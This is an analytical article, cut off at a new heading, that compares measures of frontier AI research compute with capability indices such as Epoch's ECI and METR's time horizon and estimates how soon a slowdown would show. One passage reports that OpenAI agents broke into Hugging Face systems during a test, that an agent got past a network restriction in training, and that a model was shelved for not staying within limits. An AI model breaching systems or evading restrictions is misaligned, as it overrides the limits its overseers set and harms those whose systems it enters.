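At Anthropic, research spending appears to have grown faster than total compute spending, while at OpenAI it probably grew more slowly. OpenAI's compute bill rose from about $6.8 billion in 2024 to a reported $16 billion in 2025. Research took roughly half of the 2025 total, or about $8 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024. On these rough figures, the total grew 2.4-fold and research only 1.6-fold. Growth in total compute spending would therefore have been too low an estimate of research growth at Anthropic and too high an estimate at OpenAI.

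The line for training, research and internal use does not measure research compute alone, because it includes Anthropic's staff using its models for ordinary work. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how much goes to training, research and customers. The same chips can do several of these jobs in one day. According to a source who spoke to Axios, Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce its costs.

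Epoch had earlier used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate the company's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* reported numbers, leaked shortly before the public filing, that put infrastructure spending at $7.3 billion. Epoch's total was about 7% lower, a small error for an estimate of this kind, but the comparison doesn't test the split between research and inference.

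Anthropic's prospectus gives no capacity in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip, so nobody can convert its compute bill into FLOP with much confidence. Anthropic also redacted its total commitment to future compute spending. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares two outside estimates of that total. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, and MarketWatch calculated up to $807 billion from the individual deals. MarketWatch's figure includes both firm commitments and spending that may never happen.

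The first public version of Anthropic's S-1 contained no accounts for the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was too little time to prepare them and expected them in an amendment. By 18 November, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) could put the company's third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

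That is a delay of about seven weeks, which is short enough for the figures to be useful. Anthropic was due to list its shares on 19 November, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, and listed American companies have to report every quarter. If Anthropic continues to separate compute from its other costs, its accounts could become the most useful regular series on research spending, though for only one developer.

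### Errors in using capex for research compute

Capex is easy to obtain, but it is a poor substitute for research compute because most of it does not support research at the frontier. As a rough calculation, Epoch estimates that about $68 of every $100 a company spends on a new AI data centre pays for IT hardware. The five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so their share of that hardware is less than $34. If research takes between half of a developer's compute, as at OpenAI, and two-thirds, as at Anthropic, less than $17 to $22 of the original $100 supports frontier research.

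A low share would not be a problem if it stayed constant, because capex and research compute would then grow at the same rate. But every step in the calculation can change.

#### Other customers and other assets

Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. By outside estimates, Meta was using roughly half of its AI compute in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Meta has since shifted its priorities towards frontier models, so its research compute may have grown faster than its capex. Companies' capex totals also include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's total, for example, covers warehouses as well as data centres.

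The leading developers' share of the world's AI chips has also been changing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. As long as the leading developers are gaining share, their computing power can grow faster than one would expect from global chip sales. Once they have little share left to gain, that growth can slow sharply even if capex does not fall.

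#### Leases and outside lenders

Some of the largest projects don't appear in the big four's capex. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build computing infrastructure in America. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly all of it to outside lenders. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies set up for the project borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, which they lease to the cloud company Fluidstack for Anthropic's use.

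The lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic pays rent over the years that follow. The same chips could therefore be counted in investment data when the investors sign, when the supplier delivers, or when Anthropic pays, and these dates can be years apart. A shift from buying to leasing would also lower the cloud companies' capex without reducing computing power.

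Anthropic is now moving partly away from renting computing power. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes a programme in which the company obtains chips directly from suppliers and installs them in rented data centres. Costs that used to appear as rent will then appear as capital spending, so anyone comparing spending before and after the change will have to correct for it.

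#### Price against quantity

Capex depends on the price of computing power as well as the quantity bought, so when prices fall over the long run, capex understates the growth in computing power. Epoch estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. On that basis alone, a 70% rise in spending over a year buys about 2.2 times as much new computing power as the year before.

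However, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year. According to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, spot prices, which customers pay without a long contract, later rose to more than 40% above their February low. Large, secure blocks of chips cost even more. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price.

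If a developer's bill doubles while its price per chip-hour rises by 40%, it gets only 43% more chip-hours, so its capability per dollar falls. Higher chip or memory prices similarly reduce the computing power that each dollar of capital spending buys, because they raise the cost of a server without adding any operations per second.

The totals provide slight evidence of this. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the big four spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their capex grew by about 64% in 2025 and is due to grow by about 78% in 2026. Chip sales show no matching acceleration. Higher prices could explain the gap, but companies may also be paying for buildings before they buy the chips, and the two series cover different buyers. The difference between 64% and 78% is also small enough that changes in definition could account for some of it.

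#### Double counting

AI developers' costs overlap heavily with cloud companies' capital spending. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, whose capital spending had paid for much of the equipment OpenAI used. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as rent.

Buyers and suppliers of computing power are getting harder to separate. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Meta owns a large stock of chips and rents more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. An analyst can avoid double counting by using either the owners' capital spending or the users' bills, not their sum. The users' bills are the better measure of research compute.

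### How the measures compare

No measure is best on every test. The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 6 and are judgements based on the evidence above. Reliability means how accurately a figure measures what it is meant to measure, so capex ranks first on reliability even though it is the least direct measure of research compute.

| Measure | Closeness to research compute | Timeliness | Reliability |
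|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' spending on research compute | 1: the quantity wanted, though in dollars | 4: about seven weeks for Anthropic, irregular elsewhere | 2: good totals, partly estimated splits |
| Developers' total computing power | 2: includes inference | 5: more than eight months for the end of 2025 | 4: wide intervals for most developers |
| Training compute of released models | 3: omits experiments | 6: after release, if at all | 6: missing for leading closed models of 2026 |
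| Chip sales | 4: includes all buyers | 3: quarterly, after chip companies report | 3: levels uncertain by a factor of about two |
| Data-centre capacity | 5: includes all uses of a site | 1: visible during construction | 5: many sites missing |
| Cloud companies' capex | 6: includes buildings, other businesses and price changes | 2: quarterly, after about four weeks | 1: company accounts, with differing definitions |

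## What capability scores can show, and how soon

Measuring what spending buys requires a capability score to compare with the spending. To give early warning, the measure must also reveal a slowdown sooner than the score alone would. If scores alone would reveal one within six months, a spending measure that takes nine months to react is no use as a warning. Two scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, cover enough models and years to be worth considering.

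### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. No single benchmark therefore covers the whole period since GPT-4. The ECI addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

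The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. If some students sat both papers, their marks show which paper was harder, and the examiners can allow for that in everyone else's marks. Models that have taken several benchmarks do the same job for the ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

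$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability (its ECI), and *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope *α*<sub>b</sub> sets how fast the score rises around that point. For example, ARC-AGI (a set of abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model's ECI has to rise by about 13 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and by about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML.

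The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It does not use release dates or training compute, so if the ECI rises in a straight line over time, that trend is not built into the method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the values that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

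The formula depends only on the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so adding ten to all of them would not change its output. Neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the difference in capability between those two models.

A single score hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If developers shifted their effort towards work that few benchmarks cover, the ECI would show a slowdown that users might not notice.

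### METR's time horizon

METR begins with people. It times skilled humans on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified notation, the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

The fit estimates *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With an *h* of four hours and a *β* of 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

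METR's formula is almost the same as the ECI's, but the ECI infers difficulty from how models performed, while METR measures it by how long tasks take people. A time horizon can therefore be interpreted without reference to the test itself.

The two scores agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability estimates to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. They tested it on the rest and reported an R² of 0.85. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a five-point gain on the ECI roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when Epoch launched the index.

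### How a scale can hide a slowdown

Suppose that the time horizon has doubled every four months over the past year, rising from two hours to 16, a gain of 14 hours. If it then doubles only every eight months, it will reach about 45 hours a year from now, a gain of 29. On a chart in hours, this slowdown would look like an acceleration, because the horizon would gain about twice as many hours in the second year even though its growth rate had halved.

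On a logarithmic scale, the same history is a straight line until its slope halves. Researchers nearly always use this scale for the time horizon, mainly because past progress looks roughly straight on it. This is sensible for forecasting, but it doesn't show whether going from 16 to 32 hours is worth as much as going from one to two.

The ECI has a less obvious version of the same problem, because its S-shaped formula is an assumption. If someone stretched the top of the scale and adjusted the formula to match, the new formula would predict every benchmark score just as well, but recent progress would look faster. Epoch's *FAQ* describes a ten-point jump as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, "in theory", and warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI. A halving of ECI growth is therefore only a rough indication of how much growth in usefulness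 has slowed.

### Saturated tests and changed editions

Scores on any exam rise more slowly as they near the maximum, and the ECI formula quantifies this. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%, while an increase from 160 to 170 raises it only from about 95% to 99%.

Combining benchmarks protects the ECI from this only while some of them are still hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows the loss of precision using a deliberately simple model of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In that model, a score of 50% on the tier corresponds to an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% corresponds to 176, give or take 4. Four points is more than three months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it.

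Few models do well on very new benchmarks, so nearly all scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. When stronger models arrive, the difficulty estimates change, and so do the capability scores of existing models. An early warning would have to rely on the newest capability scores, which are the least settled.

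METR has too few long tasks to measure the time horizons of the best 2026 models reliably. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR therefore can't tell whether horizons beyond that length have stalled or doubled, so the measure is of little use for detecting a slowdown at the frontier until METR adds longer tasks.

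#### Harnesses

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and a limited number of attempts. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but Ho and colleagues note that the scores it collects from elsewhere generally come from differing set-ups. Developers' comparisons can be even less consistent. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used.

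#### Editions

Revisions can change the apparent speed of progress without any change in the models. Epoch AI published a copy of METR's time horizons as they stood in late 2025, and METR issued a new edition, *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026. The two editions show very different progress over the 109 days between the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Edition of METR's horizons | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
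|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 137 minutes | 289 minutes | 2.1-fold | 102 days |
| January 2026 | 214 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.5-fold | 188 days |

In March 2026 METR made a further correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Anyone who added new figures to an old chart that spring would have seen an apparent slowdown caused by the correction.

The index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed even faster in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that it went through three versions in a week. Claude Fable 5.1's score went from 66 to 57 to 53, and GPT-6 Astra's went from 61 to 55 to 53. The models stayed the same, but Artificial Analysis had dropped a saturated test and added harder ones.

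Epoch re-estimates the whole ECI whenever it adds data, so old scores shift slightly. In the edition with data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead, with 153.31 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.06. Even small shifts like these affect growth rates. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, growth was 16.9 points a year in the September edition. It drops to 15.3 if Gemini's older score is compared with Fable's newer one.

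Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a bigger break on 4 November 2026, when the ECI switched to a Bayesian method. The old method estimated a single best value for each AI model. The new one starts by treating a very wide range of capabilities as equally likely, then uses benchmark scores to calculate the probability of each value. A model's ECI is now the average of that distribution, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

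The new statistical model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and it assumes less noise where the expected score is close to zero or 100%. Its uncertainty estimates are therefore better founded, and analysts can directly compare the ranges for two AI models. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are still fixed at 150 and 130, but other models' scores can change.

One rule in the new method could delay a warning. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, so a very strong model that scores above 90% on almost every benchmark can't get one until it has scores on harder benchmarks.

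Any test of a trend should use scores from a single edition. The calculations below use the September 2026 edition, which predates the Bayesian model.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test so far for a change of pace. It looked for faster progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML.

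For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves. The first was a single straight line. The second used one line for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and another for all other models. The third was a line that bends once, at whichever date fits best. The other five all steepen over time, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

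A flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of all later models. Then it added the next model, refitted the curves, predicted again, and continued to the end of the data. Researchers call this expanding-window validation. Epoch mainly compared the curves by their average error over the six months after each fit. It also dropped observations to see whether the best curve changed, and repeated the exercise with four ways of choosing which models to include.

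Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of lines did best across those three, with reasoning models bringing a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the study gives stronger evidence that progress sped up than for any particular shape of the speed-up.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, but a real change could have gone undetected for two reasons. The benchmark gives models five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

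The three positive results are not fully independent, because the mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks. All three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and progress may have accelerated less on other tasks.

The study is a weak test for a slowdown because of the curves it uses. Five of the eight can only steepen. Only the pair of lines and the line with one bend could have shown growth slowing, and neither can represent a gradual slowdown. To look for a slowdown with this method, researchers would have to add curves that flatten.

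An earlier test by Epoch, on data up to December 2025, shows how poorly even a large change can be dated. Epoch took the 17 models that had set a record on the ECI, tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the growth rate, and found that 8 April 2024 fit best. Growth nearly doubled, from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it. When Epoch repeated the test on randomly resampled data, the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, a span of more than a year, even though the data covered 20 months after the best-fit date.

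In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the comparison and estimated growth in the ECI frontier at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for others. The first estimate is based on 13 record-setting releases and the second on ten, ending with GPT-4.5. The slower rate was about 8 in the earlier test, partly because that test went back to 2021 and divided models by date, while the new analysis starts with GPT-4 and sorts them by type. An analyst who says growth has halved needs to state the baseline. On the new estimates, a drop from 14 to 7 would still leave progress slightly faster than it was before reasoning models.

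### How long a slowdown would take to show

Along with the trend, Epoch publishes a 90% prediction interval for each week. If the trend has not changed, the next record-setting model should fall within that interval nine times out of ten. The interval allows for errors in the scores, uncertainty about the slope, and the scatter of models around the trend line.

On 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the trend stood at 161.95 and the lower edge of the band at 158.91, about three points below. Suppose that the frontier was exactly on trend that day and that growth then halved, from 14.2 points a year to 7.1. The lower edge rises by about 13 points a year, a little more slowly than the trend because the band widens as it goes. The time for the edge to catch up with the frontier is the gap divided by the difference in speed:

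$$\frac{161.95 - 158.91}{13.0 - 7.1} \approx 0.52 \text{ years}$$

Even if growth were cut in half, the frontier would stay within the normal range for six months. On 10 December it would be at 165.52, just above the range's lower edge of 165.45. A week later it would be at 165.66, just below the edge, which would by then be at 165.70.

Other cases follow from the same table.

| What happens from 9 June 2026 | Time until the frontier leaves the band |
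|---|---|
| Growth stops and Fable 5's score of 162.48 remains the record | A little over 3 months |
| Growth halves, starting on trend | About 6 months |
| Growth halves, starting from Fable 5's score | About 7 months |
| Growth falls by a quarter, starting on trend | About 16 months, if the edge keeps rising at the same rate |

These times are slightly optimistic. When the slowed frontier reaches the edge of the band, an average new model would land on that edge, so any one release has roughly an even chance of still falling inside the band. The frontier also moves only when someone releases a better model, which happened every 53 days on average in the September data, with one gap of 104 days. Epoch then has to collect enough benchmark scores to place the model.

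Even if the trend hasn't changed, one release in 20 should fall below the band and set off a false alarm. With about seven records a year, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is around 30%, if releases are independent. Requiring two low scores in a row would remove most of these false alarms but delay a warning by nearly two months.

The late-2025 edition of METR's time horizons shows how convincing a false alarm can look. From OpenAI's o1 to its o3, the horizon doubled every 98 days. Progress then seemed to slow sharply twice in a row, with the doubling time rising to 192 days from o3 to GPT-5 and to 440 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and the doubling time from GPT-5 to that model was 102 days. Opus 4.5's horizon is very uncertain, with an interval from just under two hours to more than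 20, so the evidence for this apparent recovery was no stronger than the evidence for the slowdown.

Ho and colleagues ran the only direct test of detection speed. They simulated benchmark scores for a world in which capability growth suddenly doubled at a known time, then estimated capabilities from the scores alone. They fitted a line with one bend to the capability frontier and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. With moderate noise, detection took two to three months when all models accelerated.

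Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had little effect. In simulations with no change, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible changes that deserve a closer look.

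When they also applied it to real data, it found a bend in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast. That is just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold, so the largest known change of pace in the series would not have triggered the alarm.

Their detection time of two to three months probably does not apply to slowdowns, which they did not test. If growth starts at 14 points a year, doubling it adds 14 points a year but halving it removes only seven, so the frontier moves away from the old trend half as fast. A slowdown also produces fewer record scores, and so fewer data points. Doubling their figure gives four to six months, close to the result from Epoch's band.

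The ECI would take about six months to show a halving of growth, and longer to show a milder slowdown, so a spending signal must appear sooner than that to give early warning. If developers mask weaker returns by spending more, the signal could lead the ECI by a year or more. The lead is much shorter if spending and capability growth slow at the same time, because a change at the start of a quarter appears in company accounts only after the quarter has ended and the company has reported. At Anthropic's recent pace that takes about 20 weeks, which leaves a lead of six or seven weeks for a halving of growth, and only if a single quarter's figures are convincing.

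### Pauses and withheld releases

The frontier includes only released models. In late summer 2026, developers delayed training and held back a model for reasons unrelated to returns on computing power.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

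In investment data, an episode like this looks much like falling returns. Chips, leases and power contracts cost the same whether or not a training run is under way, so spending continues. The score doesn't change, because nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model. Capability gained per dollar therefore falls, even if every completed run did as well as its scaling law predicted.

At 14 points a year, a two-week delay would leave the frontier about half a point below the trend line, which is far too little to notice. A 12-week delay would leave it about 3.3 points below, enough to reach the lower edge of Epoch's band in early September. That assumes every leading developer stops for 12 weeks. If only one does, its rivals' releases keep the frontier closer to the trend, although the developer's own record of spending and results still looks worse.

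The timing in 2026 made a visible gap unlikely. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the pauses, and Epoch put it at 167 on the ECI, above the trend value of 165.3 at the time. If the top score had stayed at 167, it would have remained inside the band until late January 2027. The pauses could therefore have hidden a real slowdown for months, since anyone who noticed weak scores that autumn could have attributed them to the pauses.

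If progress was only delayed, new models should return to the old trend line, or close to it, once releases resume. If returns have fallen, each new model should land further below it. The first evidence after the pauses points towards a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, 6.2 on the company's own test of professional work and 9 on a test of scientific computing. These are a developer's figures for its own product, on tests with no fixed relation to the ECI, so they cannot show whether the frontier is back on its trend line. To find out, Epoch would have to refit the trend with its new method and include several releases from after the pauses.

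## Capability gained per dollar and per doubling of spending

An analyst with a capability score and a spending series has to decide how to divide one by the other. The three obvious ratios can give different results for the same years.

### Three ratios

Points per dollar is the year's gain in the frontier score divided by the year's spending. If *F*<sub>t</sub> is the frontier ECI at the end of year *t* and *S*<sub>t</sub> is spending during that year, it is

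$$\frac{F_t - F_{t-1}}{S_t}$$

Points per doubling divides the same gain by the number of times spending doubled:

$$\frac{F_t - F_{t-1}}{\log_2(S_t / S_{t-1})}$$

A 41% rise in spending counts as half a doubling, and a fourfold rise counts as two.

The elasticity of time horizon to compute uses METR's time horizon *H* and the training compute *C* of the leading models:

$$E = \frac{\ln(H_t / H_{t-1})}{\ln(C_t / C_{t-1})}$$

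An *E* of 1.2 means that 10% more compute goes with a time horizon about 12% longer. *E* is a cruder measure than the elasticity in Whitfill and colleagues' equation because it doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods.

Points per dollar falls even in years of steady progress, so it cannot show that returns are slowing. Points per doubling stays constant as long as each proportional increase in spending produces the same gain, so a fall may mean that returns have weakened. The same is true of the elasticity, and chip prices do not affect it, because analysts count compute in FLOP.

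Only changes in these ratios are meaningful. Epoch AI warns that the slope of the ECI has no absolute meaning, but that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. A gain of 15 points per doubling of spending is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, but a drop to 10 would be worth explaining.

### The ratios from 2023 to 2026

Every score in the table comes from the September 2026 edition of the ECI. The capex figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which has the advantage of being one continuous series but does not name the companies. Its 2026 figure must be partly a forecast because the year is not over.

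| Year | Frontier ECI at year end | Gain | Capex ($ billion) | Doublings of capex | Points per $100 billion | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 126.2 | unknown | 154 | −0.05 | – | – |
| 2024 | 142.7 | 16.5 | 241 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 25.5 |
| 2025 | 155.1 | 12.4 | 416 | 0.79 | 3.0 | 15.7 |
| 2026 | 162.5 (9 June) | 14 (trend) | 777 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 15.5 |

The gain for 2023 can't be calculated because this edition has no models from before that year. The ratio of gain to doublings of spending would have been meaningless anyway, because capex fell slightly in 2023, from $159 billion. A gain of eight points would have come out at about −170 points per doubling.

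The gain for 2026 is the trend rate, not a measured result. By 9 June the frontier had risen 7.4 points, an annual rate of 16.9. No model in this edition had beaten that score by 1 September, so the annual rate had fallen to 11.1. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 166 in slightly later data. That score brought the rate back to about 16.

Points per dollar fell by almost three-quarters between 2024 and 2026, as they would have under an unbroken scaling law. Points per doubling fell by 38% in 2025 and then hardly changed. The big four's capex gives nearly the same result. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) puts it at $151 billion in 2023 and $246 billion in 2024. Together with the Financial Times' figures of $410 billion for 2025 and $725 billion for 2026, this gives 23.4 points per doubling in 2024, 16.8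 in 2025 and 17.0 in 2026. Points per $100 billion fell from 6.7 in 2024 to 3.0 in 2025 and 1.9 in 2026.

So neither series shows returns falling in 2026. The only possible decline is in 2025, and it depends on a single release date, that of OpenAI's o1 on 17 December 2024. If OpenAI had waited about two weeks, until January, the frontier at the end of 2024 would have been o1-mini's 136.6, and the ratio would have risen from 16.2 in 2024 to 23.4 in 2025 instead of falling sharply.

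Errors in the scores are also large for a yearly comparison. If the score for the end of 2025 is one point too high, the gain for 2025 is a point too big and the gain for 2026 a point too small. If the errors for the three models involved are independent, Epoch's 90% intervals imply a margin of about 5.5 points on the change between one year's gain and the next. With gains of around 14 points a year, the ratio would have to fall by roughly 40% before measurement error was no longer a plausible explanation. The first drop in the earlier example of masking is only 25%, so measurement error could plausibly explain it.

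The spending figures also introduce errors. investingLive (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs puts 2025 spending by the same four companies at $360 billion instead of $410 billion. Using Goldman's figure lowers the 2026 ratio from 17.0 to 13.9. An analyst who spliced it onto the $246 billion figure for 2024 would get ratios of 22.6 for 2025 and 13.9 for 2026, and might report that returns had collapsed.

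Forecasts of the current year's spending also change. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the four companies' plans for 2026 at about $650 billion in February. At that level, a 14-point gain in 2026 would have been 21 points per doubling of spending. By spring the plans had risen to $725 billion, which lowered the ratio to 17. Even guidance issued late in the year can be quite inaccurate. Fitzgerald notes that in October 2024 Amazon forecast $75 billion of capex for that year but spent $83.9 billion.

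The elasticity is harder to calculate by year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two forecasters' estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, 4 months and 4.5 months. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. With a 4-month doubling time, the horizon doubles three times a year while compute doubles 2.3 times, which gives an elasticity of 1.3. Across the full range of these estimates, the elasticity runs from 1.0 to 1.5. The forecasters' previous doubling time, 5.5 months, would have given 0.9. They revised it partly because METR's new edition showed a faster trend, so some of this apparent rise in returns came from a change in measurement.

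Calculating the elasticity for each year would require the training compute of that year's best models, which nobody outside the developers has for 2026. A rough substitute is to convert ECI gains into doublings of the horizon, using Epoch's observation that five ECI points once corresponded to about one doubling, and to assume that compute grew exactly fivefold every year. This gives an elasticity of 1.4 in 2024, 1.1 in 2025 and about 1.2 in 2026. But because the assumed compute growth is the same every year, these numbers only restate the ECI gains in different units and add no information about returns.

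### Lagged spending and chip capacity

Dividing a year's gain by the same year's capex ignores the lead time between spending and capability. Analysts can correct for this by comparing each gain with the previous year's growth in spending, or by replacing dollars with the computing power of newly sold chips. Epoch AI estimates that this computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since.

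| Points per doubling of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, same year | 25.5 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| Capex, previous year | not meaningful | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| New chip capacity, same year | 12.5 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| New chip capacity, previous year | 6.4 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

Returns in 2025 fell by more than a third when measured against same-year capex, but rose by almost half when measured against the previous year's chip capacity. The 2024 figure of 6.4 is low because chip sales surged the year before, and much of that surge went to serving the first wave of chatbot users. From 2025 to 2026, the four versions range from a 7% fall to a 13% rise, all well within the error. The chip figures are also smoother than they should be, because Epoch's 2.5-fold increase is an average for the whole period since 2024.

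In Vanguard's series, capex growth rose from 56% in 2024 to 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, while the ECI kept rising by around 14 points a year. We would expect this pattern if developers were spending more to mask weaker returns, but in that case chip sales should also have accelerated, and they did not.

Developers train models on all the chips they have running, not just new ones, so the g
ain is better measured against total computing power. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which puts that year's gain at 7.8 points per doubling. Measured against OpenAI's own computing power, which grew about fourfold, the gain was 6.2 points per doubling. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, so their capex slightly overstates how fast the total grew.

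The choice of lag matters more for the future than for the past. Vanguard's consensus forecast for 2027 capex is about $1.1 trillion, a rise of 42%, or half a doubling. At 15.5 points per doubling of same-year capex, the frontier would gain about eight points in 2027. At 17.8 points per doubling of the previous year's capex, it would gain 16. There is not yet enough data to tell whether progress in 2027 would be sharply slower or slightly faster.

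### Three hard cases

#### A new training method

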